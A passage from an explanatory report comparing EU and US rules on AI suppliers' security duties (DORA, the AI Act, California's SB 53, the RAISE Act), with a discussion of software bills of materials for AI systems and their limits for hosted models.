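DORA also lets the EU's financial supervisors oversee suppliers that many firms depend on. Their first list, in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. If a bank buys a model through one of these clouds, the supervisors directly oversee the cloud company but don't examine the model.

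| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires | Who benefits directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Provider that processes personal data for a builder | Notice of a breach without undue delay | The builder |
| AI Act | Providers of the most capable models | Adequate security, reports of serious incidents | The Commission |
| AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Documentation of the model's abilities and limits | Builders |
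| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of apps and other software products | A warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 | Authorities and affected users |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and similar firms | Contract terms, a register of suppliers, incident reports | Financial supervisors |
| DORA | Suppliers on the supervisors' list | Cooperation with direct oversight | Financial supervisors |

### The United States

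The US has no general federal law on how well an AI provider must protect its models. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives customers about its security, so a provider's public promises have some legal weight. Every state also has a law requiring notice to people whose personal data is stolen.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, goes furthest in regulating AI itself. It applies to companies that develop the largest models and have yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft and modification. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But stealing or tampering with the weights counts as such an incident only if it leads to death or injury. Tampering that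 altered refund decisions at a thousand small firms would not require a report on that ground. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027 with a 72-hour deadline for reports.

In policy proposals from June 2026, Anthropic went further, arguing that developers should publish a risk report at least every six months and report critical incidents to the government soon after they happen. It also said states should keep their full power to legislate if there is no strong federal law. Like most American law on advanced AI, the proposals concern catastrophic harm, and they would do little for a firm whose tickets were stolen.

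### Ingredient lists for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a program. On 12 May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum contents for the SBOMs of AI systems, which CISA released jointly with its G7 partners. These add to the minimum contents of an ordinary SBOM, because the group treats AI systems as software too.

CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) followed on 29 July, with agencies from many countries as co-authors. It updates the ordinary list, which dated from 2021. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* says the new version applies to AI software and to software that customers use over the internet, and advises firms that buy software to ask for such lists.

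Both texts are voluntary. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis' note *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), the AI guidance could help companies meet some of their duties under the AI Act. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of software products to draw up a basic list, but they won't have to publish it.

The best argument for these lists is speed. When the tainted version of the Mistral SDK appeared, every builder had to find out whether it had that version anywhere, including inside products it had bought. A firm with up-to-date lists can search them in minutes instead of writing to each supplier and waiting for a reply. A list can also reveal dependencies that a supplier hasn't advertised, such as the Chinese model inside Cursor's Composer 2.

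Critics object that a list can't describe the state of a hosted model. The list might give the model's name, its version, a fingerprint of the weights and the sources of its training data. But Larkdesk can't check the fingerprint, and a list of data sources wouldn't reveal poisoned documents. The filters, router and hidden instructions can change within a day of the list's publication. Providers also have reasons to leave things out, since a detailed list would help rivals and attackers.

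Component lists are still worth having, although the objection is right about hidden changes to a model. Most of the attacks that reached builders in 2026 came through installed software and suppliers' systems, and lists are most useful for these. Larkdesk should ask its provider for a list of the components in the provider's SDK and apps. It should also keep a list for its own product, which it can generate from its lock file in a few minutes.

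Providers could partly close the gap for hosted models by labelling each answer with the versions of the model, filters and instructions that produced it. If an answer led to a refund, Larkdesk could save the label with the refund record. An intruder who controlled the provider's systems might forge the labels, but in the more common cases Larkdesk would know at once that something had changed and which part to ask the provider about.
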